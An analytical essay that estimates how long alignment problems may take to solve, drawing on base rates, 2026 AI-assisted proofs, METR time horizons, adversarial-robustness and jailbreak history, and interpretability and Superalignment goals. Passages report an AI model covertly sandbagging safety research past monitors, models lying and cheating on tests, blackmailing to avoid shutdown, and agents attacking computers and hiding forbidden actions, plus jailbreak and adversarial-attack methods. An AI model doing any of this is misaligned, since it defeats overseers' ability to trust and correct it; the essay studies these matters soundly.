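Suppose yearly effort has grown at a steady rate g for a long time and has now reached one unit a year. All the past effort then adds up to 1/g units. If the growth continues, the next m years will add (e^(gm) − 1)/g units, and the formula becomes:

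chance = 1 − e^(−gm)

If yearly effort grows by roughly 10% a year (g = 0.1), the chance of a solution within ten years is 63%. At g = 0.2 it is 86%. The problem's age no longer affects the chance, because most of the work in such a field is recent. The half-life is the time it takes yearly effort to double, about seven years at g = 0.1.

These chances are far above the 6–10% for a famous conjecture, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold. They assume that yearly effort keeps growing, and if it levels off today, they fall to 50% and 67%. The formula also keeps Laplace's assumption that success could easily come early.

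Davidson's remedy for that problem, a more realistic starting chance, works for effort as well as for years. Suppose that, before anyone started, we would have given a research problem an even chance of being solved only after nine times the effort made so far. We then add that amount to the past effort in the formula.

| Chance of a solution within ten years | g = 0.1 | g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort keeps growing | 63% | 86% |
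| Effort stays at today's level | 50% | 67% |
| Effort keeps growing, but we expected a hard problem | 15% | 39% |

The record of famous conjectures is a rough check on the simple formula, which predicts a constant solution rate equal to g. A constant rate fits the record well. But if effort in mathematics grew by only 2% a year, the formula gives a half-life of 35 years, whereas the two estimates from the record are 69 and 117 years. The formula was therefore too optimistic by a factor of two or three, and by more if the number of mathematicians grew faster than 2% a year, as it may well have. For a problem that looks hard, the bottom row of the table is a better model than the top one.

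### Do more researchers mean faster research?

Counting effort this way also assumes that a thousand researcher-years produce the same progress whether ten people work for a century or a thousand people work for a year. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks this is badly wrong for alignment. He says researchers "stack" if a team four times the size finishes in about a quarter of the time, and that alignment researchers mostly don't. Leading such research takes intuition, and there are so many possible approaches that each new leader tends to pursue a different one. A second leader therefore hardly speeds up the first, though assistants might make a leader twice as fast.

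Soares illustrates this with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would eventually work, but each takes 30 years. The field then needs 30 years from the day the first leader started, however many others join. It could take even longer, because only people who have grown up with the failures of earlier approaches may be able to see the one that works.

The usual reply is that separate lines of work can run in parallel, and the field needs only one of them to succeed. How much this helps depends on how much the time each line takes can vary. If each takes between 20 and 40 years, with every duration in between equally likely, one line takes 30 years on average. The fastest of four takes 24 on average, and the fastest of nineteen takes 21. Adding more lines can't bring the time below 20 years. But if each line has the same small chance of a breakthrough every year, with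 an average wait of 30 years, then the average wait for the first breakthrough from four lines is seven and a half years, a quarter as long, even though none of the researchers help one another.

Soares accepts that extra lines of research help a little. I think the history of protein structure prediction supports a stronger version of the reply. Some people worked out how to use evolutionary data, others developed neural networks for unrelated purposes, and DeepMind combined the two. An observer in 2005 would have seen several groups that did not stack. Soares's evidence includes failed attempts to get researchers to stack, but it comes from a small field over a short time.

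Measurements of research productivity suggest that large increases in staff produce less than proportional increases in speed. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Researchers may get in one another's way, and the remaining improvements may also be harder, but the figure does not separate these two effects. It also describes steady progress along a known path, not the time needed to solve a stated problem.

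A forecaster can allow for this by assuming that research speed rises with some power of the number of researchers. With a power of one half, a team four times the size works twice as fast, and g in the formula becomes g/2. The ten-year chance at g = 0.1 then falls from 63% to 39%. One half is only an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of the right power for alignment.

### The proofs of 2026

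According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), OpenAI later set 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and they solved it in 88 hours. It would be hard to put that many people on one problem. The total was 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for a single agent. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the question as unresolved for roughly 90 years.

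The agents took 88 hours to complete whatever serial steps remained in September 2026. AI systems still have to do such steps in order, but they can do some of them much faster than people. The 88 hours don't measure how long the whole problem took, because the agents started with everything mathematicians had published in those 90 years, and there is also the dispute over unpublished work.

AI systems had a part in settling several other long-standing problems within a few months.

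| Problem | Posed | Outcome | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | proved, November 2026 | 167 |
| Navier–Stokes | 1930s | settled, September 2026 | about 90 |
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 1946 | disproved, May 2026 | 80 |
| VP versus VNP | 1979 | proved different, November 2026 | 47 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | disproved, October 2026 | 27 |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | proved, October 2026 | 24 |
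| P versus NP | 1971 | open in early December 2026 | 55 |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists had relied on it to show that many other problems were hard. According to Anthropic's account, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal model made the core discovery on 16 October with no human input. Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the release. Aaronson's October post *The Mathocalypse* covers the Unique Games proof. A specialist said that proof used a completely new construction, so it would be hard to describe it as finishing work that people had nearly completed.

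A table of famous successes exaggerates the change because I chose problems that had seen progress. The Millennium Prize problems are a fairer test because the Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the list of seven in 2000. Between then and the end of 2025, mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. The seven problems were open for a combined total of about 157 years in that period, so the solution rate was about 0.6% per problem per year, similar to that of other famous conjectures. In 2026, AI helped settle at least two of the remaining six, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. That is a rate of at least a third in one year, or about fifty times the old rate. At the old rate, the chance of two or more solutions in a year was less than one in a thousand.

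Two solutions are too few to estimate the new rate precisely, and the problems still on the list may be the ones least suited to AI. But adjusting the old base rates for the number of human mathematicians could not account for a jump nearly this large, so those rates no longer apply to famous problems in mathematics.

Companies that announce a famous proof do not usually say what else their agents tried and failed to solve, so we can't calculate a success rate from the announcements. We know more about failures on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions, many of them obscure. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Thomas Bloom collected more than a thousand of them on a website, which AI companies then used as a test. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its system on 700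 problems marked as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team solved 9 out of 353, at a few hundred dollars each, and left the other 97% unsolved.

The Erdős problems also show why effort is a better measure than age. Some had been open for decades mainly because hardly anyone had looked at them, so an old problem may have had only a few weeks of serious work. On Christmas Day 2025, two amateurs thought they had the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem, but someone else pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

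In his 2000 essay *Rough Structure and Classification*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted that computers would overtake people at proving theorems within the century, after a short golden age in which the two worked together. He didn't say how long the golden age would last, so we can't score that part. It may have begun, since human mathematicians substantially improved the AI's unit distance result within weeks. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the AI's original result for a leading journal "without any hesitation". But Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has already stopped trying to solve more because "there is no point anymore".

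### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks a more general measure called the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach about 270 hours, or seven working weeks, a year later.

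The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR's figures for human working time come from a limited number of attempts, and some are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times could still make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

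A forecaster can still overreact to one new result. In January 2026, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The November figure was 27 hours, close to the original forecast. METR had introduced harder tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is loose, but the original forecast looks better than the revision.

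AI agents perform much worse on companies' own work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They do well at monitoring training runs but fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks in one category. These results suggest a time horizon of a few hours on real work, perhaps a tenth of METR's figure. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at the stricter standard of 80% success, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's.

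If real work followed the same trend, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam thinks the delay is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. The comparison may understate what AI can do in real work, since employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. Even so, a forecaster estimating how much AI will speed up a project should prefer records of similar projects to a benchmark.

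We also can't put METR's doubling time into the effort formula, because an agent that can do tasks twice as long is not equivalent to twice as many researchers. Treating them as equivalent would give g = 2.3 and a 90% chance of solving any open problem within a year.

The best direct estimate of the overall speed-up is much smaller. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential company data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the main finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and says AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure. If a problem has a 1% chance of being solved each year, doubling that rate raises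 its chance of being solved within ten years from 10% to only 18%.

### Work that a proof checker can't mark

AI may have sped up mathematics much more than AI research because a computer can check a proof. Several of the 2026 proofs came with versions in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. Companies can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, rewarding only correct ones, then run thousands of agents and discard whatever fails the check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that work whose results are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. An exact check is not always enough, since P versus NP remains unsolved even though a proof would be just as easy to verify.

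Much alignment work has no such check. In METR's latest tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, a common task in safety research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. The newest was "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below" a year earlier.

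Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, separates the parts of alignment research by how easy they are to specify and check. Running a fully described experiment is the easiest to automate, and in March 2026 Africa expected AI to take over nearly all such work within 6 to 12 months. That looks too fast given the OpenAI figures, although the 12-month deadline had not passed by December. Turning a vague worry into a precise question, such as what a test for a deceptive model would have to measure, is much harder to automate. Africa thought AI might make people about twice as fast at this within 18 months, but could not replace their judgment about which version of the question captures the real concern.

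If Africa is right, the part of research that AI speeds up least will soon take most of the time. Suppose a problem would take people 20 years, with 10 spent running experiments and 10 working out what to test. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast and the thinking twice as fast, the total falls to six years. If AI doesn't speed up the thinking, the total is 11 years, and even instant experiments would only reduce it to 10. Some experiments also have a minimum length, because a training run takes weeks whether a person or an AI designed it.

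AI companies are counting on a large speed-up in research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and hopes it will help solve alignment. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company says it has already built a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under direction. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Published attempts to automate safety research have had partial success. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic asked AI agents to find a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Single agents succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%, so adding AI researchers helped to some degree in this case. But the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the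 goal, and nobody auditing a new model would know it.

An AI system may also work less hard on safety than on other research. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on a set of coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as research to make AI more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap, so not all AI systems do this. But a company that measured how much Astra sped up ordinary research would have overestimated its contribution to safety research by more than half.

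## Predictions already made about alignment problems

The base rates and speed-ups discussed so far come from other fields, but alignment has a short record of its own. Since 2021, companies and forecasters have given dates for solving several alignment problems. Most of those dates have not arrived, and most were goals, stated without a probability of meeting them. Adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model misbehave, have the longest measured record.

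### Adversarial inputs since 2013

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues, mostly at Google, reported that they could alter a photograph of a school bus so slightly that a person saw no difference, but a neural network labeled it an ostrich. Other networks often misclassified the altered pictures too. The general idea of altering an input to get past a classifier was old, since spammers had been rewording messages to evade filters for at least ten years. But these networks were close to matching people on ordinary photographs, so it was surprising that such a small change could make them fail.

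Researchers soon announced defences, and other researchers broke them. In November 2015 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that the first one produces. In one test it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to under 0.5%. Nine months later Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an attack that beat it every time. An attacker normally calculates which small changes to the pixels will increase the network's error the most. Many failed defences only made that calculation give useless answers, so an attacker who found another way to do it could still exploit the weakness.

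Carlini helped to run four large re-tests of published defences.

| Year | Defences tested | Number broken |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 methods for detecting altered images | 10 |
| 2018 | 9 that a leading conference had just accepted | 7, one of them only partly |
| 2020 | 13 from leading conferences | 13 |
| 2025 | 12 for language models | 12, most of them over 90% of the time |

In total, 42 of the 44 defences were broken. The true share is probably lower, because the testers chose most of the defences themselves and had little reason to pick ones that looked unbreakable. Still, the announcement of a defence is very weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem. It would be sensible to count the problem as solved only after a defence has survived a year or two of attacks by people who know how it works.

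One defence that survived in 2018 was adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout its training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. Researchers have usually measured progress since then on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, letting the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images the network still gets right. The figures below all come from the same standard set of attacks.

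| Year | Best robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44% | Adversarial training |
| 2019 | 60% | Half a million extra photographs |
| 2020 | 66% | Larger networks |
| 2023 | 71% | Millions of computer-generated images |
| 2024 | 74% | A better balance of network size and data |

The best networks score over 99% when there is no attacker. Robust accuracy rose by 22 points between mid-2017 and late 2020, but by only 8 in the next three and a half years. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who reached 74% in 2024, estimated that with more computing power the method would eventually level off at about 90%. They also tested people on altered images and estimated that humans score about 90% too, because some of the alterations change what the picture seems to show. A forecaster could therefore use 90% as the end point for human-level robustness on this test, and the best network was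 16 points short of that ten years after the discovery.

The best forecast on record for an alignment problem was also about this benchmark. In August 2021, Steinhardt paid Hypermind's forecasters to predict progress on four benchmarks, including this one. They expected 70.4% by June 2022, but the best result by then was 66.6%, and nobody passed 70.4% until February 2023. The error ratio is about 1.7, compared with 0.24 for the same forecasters on the MATH benchmark. The robustness benchmark was the only one of the four on which they expected too much progress. One benchmark over one year can't establish a rule, but this result is a reason not to assume that progress on alignment problems will be as fast as it has been on mathematics.

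### From altered pictures to jailbreaks

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used a similar method on language models. Their program searched for strings of apparently meaningless characters that would make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They found the strings using models whose inner workings were public, and many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. People were already writing prompts by hand that had the same effect, known as jailbreaks.

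Jailbreaks are harder to score than altered pictures. An attacker can write any text, so there is no equivalent of the limit of 8 steps, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. In 2025 Javier Rando, Carlini and two colleagues argued that the field had moved to problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They warned that another decade of work might bring no meaningful progress. Their warning is close to a forecast, but they gave no probability, and it would be hard to judge whether progress was "meaningful".

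Attacks have become harder, however. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one. The institute had still found such jailbreaks in every system it tested. The problem remains open after 13 years if solving it means building a model that nobody can jailbreak, but some companies may be close to a model that takes more effort to jailbreak than most criminals can manage.

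Anthropic met one dated goal in this area early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. (A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they find.) The company had "moderate confidence" of meeting its target date of 1 January 2027. It finished on 6 October 2026, which gives an error ratio of 0.7.

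The goal covered safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic describes a comparison with bounties only for its biological classifiers, and the company judged the result itself. A strict judge might not agree that the goal was met. The result is also a better way to find vulnerabilities, which people still have to fix.

Anthropic could also choose which goals to publish. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company describes the roadmap's goals as "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic would not have included problems that looked impossible to finish within a year or two. Some of the roadmap's dates have slipped for reasons other than difficulty. Anthropic moved the first phase of its "moonshot" research projects from 15 May to 30 September 2026 because it wanted the staff and resources for a different goal.

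### Inspecting a model

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers who could see inside a model might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Searching for jailbreaks one at a time can't show that none are left.

Amodei dates the first period of this research to 2014–2020, when it dealt with image models. Researchers found, for example, a part of one network that detected cars by checking for wheels underneath. Anthropic turned to language models in 2021 and was held up for some time because most individual units, called neurons, responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. This happens because a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons.

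A technique called the sparse autoencoder finds combinations of neurons that match a single concept. Anthropic used it to find over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean the company had found at most about 3% of them. Its researchers had also begun to trace how concepts lead to one another. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first activates "Texas" and then "Austin".

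According to the essay, Anthropic's goal was to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said that he "would bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). The two outcomes sound similar. If they are the same, and his bet is right, the error ratio for the company's goal will be between 2 and 6.

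The goal had an earlier date than the bet because he feared that AI might advance too quickly for the field to finish in time. He thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them without understanding how they work. The bet is therefore a better estimate of how long the research will take than the 2027 goal, which was based on when Anthropic wanted the result.

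Neither date has passed, although "by 2027" could mean by the start of the year, which is less than a month away. Since the essay, two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped making full understanding of a model their main aim. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on safety, where it could measure progress by experiment. Earlier that year, the team had found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests.

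Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. Another reason was that AI systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why.

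These changes are strong evidence against any early date for a complete account of how a model works. They matter less for the 2027 goal, which requires only detection. If anything, the team is now working on that goal more directly. It has had some success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence, and work with an 18-month horizon would not produce results until the middle of 2028.

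Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, doubts that the goal is realistic. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a personal reply to Amodei's essay, Nanda writes that he no longer expects interpretability to provide highly reliable safeguards against powerful AI. He argues that developers should use it alongside other methods, none of which is dependable alone.

It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met its goal, because nobody can count the undetected flaws in a model. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting flaws and testing whether others find them. In one such exercise, which Amodei mentions, one group trained a hidden flaw into a model, and three of four other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. A company could repeat this with a hundred different flaws and require the teams to find at least ninety. Even then, flaws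 that arise by accident might be harder to find than planted ones.

Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, had suggested a smaller end point two years earlier. In a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he said interpretability had no "slam dunk" results on language models yet. He would count it as a really cool result if researchers learned something new about a GPT-4-sized reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Two judges could at least check whether the finding was new.

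### OpenAI's four years

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set the most ambitious alignment deadline so far. It announced a team under Leike and Sutskever that aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", so that people could oversee AI more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

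The goal's four-year deadline is July 2027, which has not yet passed. OpenAI gave no probability of success, but said that it was optimistic and that success was not guaranteed. In a footnote, it specified that the evidence must convince "the machine learning and safety community" that the problem is solved. This is a clearer end point than most alignment goals have, and a poll could settle whether it had been reached, but OpenAI did not say what share of the community would be enough. That would matter if, for example, two-thirds of machine learning researchers accepted a result that hardly anybody at MIRI believed.

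Leike told AXRP where the four years came from. The team wanted a goal that was ambitious but felt achievable, and a solution that would still arrive in time to be useful if AI progressed very fast. As with Anthropic's 2027 goal, the date depended partly on when people would need the answer. He also explained the intermediate steps:

- **By July 2025**, the team would have a good idea of which techniques could align an AI system that does alignment research, and nearly all of the remaining work would be engineering.
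- **By July 2026**, it would be mostly done with building that automated researcher, provided that AI had become capable enough.
- **By July 2027**, it would have used the automated researcher to work out how to align a superintelligence.

This schedule allowed two years for the ideas and two for the engineering. The histories of fusion power and the human genome suggest that only the engineering could have been scheduled with any confidence. Leike, however, thought that alignment was "very tractable" because plenty of good ideas had not yet been tried rigorously, and he had become much more optimistic over the previous two years.

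The team lasted ten months. In December 2023 it published its best-known result, on using a weak model to supervise a strong one. GPT-4, trained on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was much better than its supervisor, but worse than it could have done with correct answers. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

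A list of research tasks would not have included the departure of both leaders within a year. But many of the curriculum teams Fox remembered also never finished, so a forecaster in 2023 should have allowed a substantial chance that the team would not exist in 2027.

Leike promised on AXRP that if the team missed its goal, "we have to tell the public". He now works at Anthropic, and the people who made the promise no longer have a team to report on. The dates for the 2025 and 2026 steps have also passed. Nobody has shown that most of what remains in aligning a superintelligence is engineering, and Christiano's view that no current approach has better than even odds suggests that it isn't. OpenAI could still say that the 2026 step depended on having an AI system that could do an alignment researcher's work, which the company did not have. Leike had said that without one the project might take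 longer, "but for the best reasons", because less capable AI would also make the problem less urgent.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set new dates for automating research in general: a research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely at these goals. OpenAI says it has built the intern, but judges could easily disagree about whether it has, because human interns vary a great deal. If the automated researcher arrives on time and can do alignment research, that part of the Superalignment plan will have taken 4.7 years instead of three, an error ratio of about 1.6.

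### Theory without dates

Other researchers hoped to solve alignment in theory before anyone built a dangerous system. MIRI's 2014 research agenda described several mathematical problems but gave no dates for solving them. One was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Another was how to design a system that would let its operators correct it or switch it off.

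In September 2016, less than two years after the agenda, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published an answer to much of the first problem. Their method satisfies a long list of conditions for good reasoning but is far too slow to run in practice. The second problem stayed open. MIRI began a different, mostly unpublished programme in 2017 and announced at the end of 2020 that the programme had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and it has prioritised policy and public communication since then.

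Recording each problem separately would overstate the progress. The first problem took under two years to solve, which is very fast compared with famous conjectures, but the solution did not bring MIRI much closer to an AI system that people could safely build. Any reference class for alignment has to distinguish theorems that might help from results that people can use.

The Alignment Research Center came closer to a usable end point. In December 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system's internal calculations may register the theft, but people who train it using the camera footage will reward it for reporting that the diamond is safe. The problem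 is how to train it to report what it has registered rather than what a person watching the footage would believe.

The centre tests a proposed solution by trying to describe a case, however unlikely, in which the training would produce a system that reports the wrong thing. One such case is enough to reject the proposal, so failure is easy to judge. Success is never quite final, because somebody may think of a new case later. In early 2022 the centre offered prizes of up to $50,000 and received 197 proposals. It paid out $274,000 for useful ideas, but none of them solved the problem. It has since worked on the theory needed for a solution, but has not published a date by which it expects to have one.

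Slow progress is weak evidence of difficulty when few people are working on a problem. In early 2023 there were perhaps 300 full-time researchers in technical AI safety, compared with tens of thousands in machine learning as a whole. If we count effort instead of years, both theory problems are still young. But researchers have written thousands of papers about adversarial robustness, so its slow progress is harder to explain by neglect.

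### What surveyed researchers expect

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, some respondents answered questions about alignment, based on Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. 36% said this problem was harder than other problems in AI, and 21% said it was much harder. A majority also considered it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

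The 57% majority is a reason to use a longer estimate for alignment than for a typical AI problem, but it doesn't show how much longer. The respondents had just read a summary that presented the problem as serious, and most of them don't work on it. They also thought long-unsolved mathematics problems were very hard, and their forecasts for those turned out to be far too long.

Two of the survey's questions are close to dated forecasts about inspecting models. The first was whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the choices of typical leading AI systems. The median answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance of 10% to 40%, and 20% of the 912 respondents gave it better than even odds. The second was whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The median answer was "even chance".

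Together, these answers imply a median forecast of about 20 years, to 2043. That is roughly two to four times as long as Amodei's 5 to 10 years, though the end points differ. The questions also differ, because "at least some" systems is an easier standard than "typical" ones. The 2028 question is more useful because it can be checked in two years and defines "true reasons" in a way researchers could test.

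None of these questions asked when alignment would be solved. The forecasting site Metaculus has asked whether the "control problem" will be solved before AI reaches a weak form of human-level generality. A forecaster could be confident about which will happen first without having any idea when either will.

### Which of these anyone could score

The table lists the dated forecasts and goals, and whether two hostile judges could agree on the result from the wording alone.

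| Made in | Forecast or goal | Due | State in December 2026 | Could judges agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Hypermind: 70.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | June 2022 | Reached February 2023, ratio 1.7 | Yes |
| July 2023 | OpenAI: core challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Not yet due; team dissolved | Only with an agreed poll |
| July 2023 | Leike: automated alignment researcher mostly done | July 2026 | Not reached, but conditional on AI progress | No |
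| Late 2023 | Surveyed researchers: users can know AI's true reasons ("unlikely") | 2028 | Not yet due | Probably |
| April 2025 | Amodei: "reliably detect most model problems" | 2027 | Not yet due | No |
| April 2025 | Amodei: reliable diagnosis of very advanced AI | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due | No |
| October 2025 | Altman: AI research intern | September 2026 | Built, according to OpenAI | No |
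| October 2025 | Altman: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: jailbreak-finding better than its bug bounty | January 2027 | Completed October 2026, ratio 0.7 | Mostly |

Only two of the nine predictions have an error ratio, one above 1 and one below. Both concern narrow measures that could improve a great deal without making superintelligent AI any easier to control. The broader goals have vaguer end points, and the broadest often have no date. For example, the first aim in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is headed "The technical problems of AI safety are solved".

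Slower AI development could also delay the deadlines. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called in November for laws to limit the speed of development, while maintaining that it is possible to build AI safely. More time would make a late solution less dangerous but would not make the original estimates more accurate. Forecasters should therefore record, for each alignment problem, both the date people will need a solution and the date they will probably have one.

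Somebody could still make the two goals for 2027 scoreable before they fall due. OpenAI's goal would need a set of researchers to poll and the share who must agree, and Anthropic's would need the number of planted flaws and how many the company's tools must find.

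## Estimating the time for three alignment problems

Too few alignment forecasts have been scored to calculate a base rate, so a forecaster has to borrow one from other fields, and the estimate depends heavily on which fields. For a problem that has been open for 13 years, the record of famous conjectures implies a 6% chance of a solution in the next ten years, while a rule that counts research effort in a fast-growing field implies 86%. People who know alignment well disagree about which estimate is more accurate, and some think counting years is a mistake.

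### The case that alignment is like protein structure

On the most hopeful view, alignment is roughly where protein structure prediction was in 2018. Researchers can measure it, companies fund work on it, and the scores have started to rise.

Jan Leike made the best case for this view in *Alignment is not solved*, a post from January 2026. Anthropic's main overall measure of alignment is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to get a model to misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another grades the transcript. By this measure, the model Anthropic released in September 2025 was much better aligned than those it had released in May, and the November model was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at about the same time. Earlier that year, models that lied and cheated on tests had worried Leike enough to write an internal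 memo, which he now says "didn't age well". Simple remedies worked. For example, some extra training data and prompts almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown.

Leike still wants an automated researcher to work out how to align a superintelligence, as in OpenAI's 2023 plan. He thinks this makes the goal much easier, because people will be able to understand the work of an automated researcher that is no better than they are. AI already does much of the routine research at Anthropic. In an informal poll, managers of its alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

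*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. An audit also finds only misbehaviour that one AI system can provoke and another can recognise. Later in 2026, AI agents attacked real computers and tried to hide forbidden actions, so good audit scores are weak evidence of how models behave outside audits.

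### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Many alignment researchers feel that a solution is much further away than Leike does. A story about the Wright brothers suggests that such feelings are weak evidence of how long a problem will take. In a speech in Paris, which *Great Aviation Quotes* dates to 5 November 1908, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years after that prediction, which gives an error ratio of 0.04.

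Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used the story in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that major inventions often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people about to make them. Someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem feels equally stuck whether the solution is one year away or thirty. Yudkowsky was writing about the arrival of advanced AI, but the argument applies just as well to alignment.

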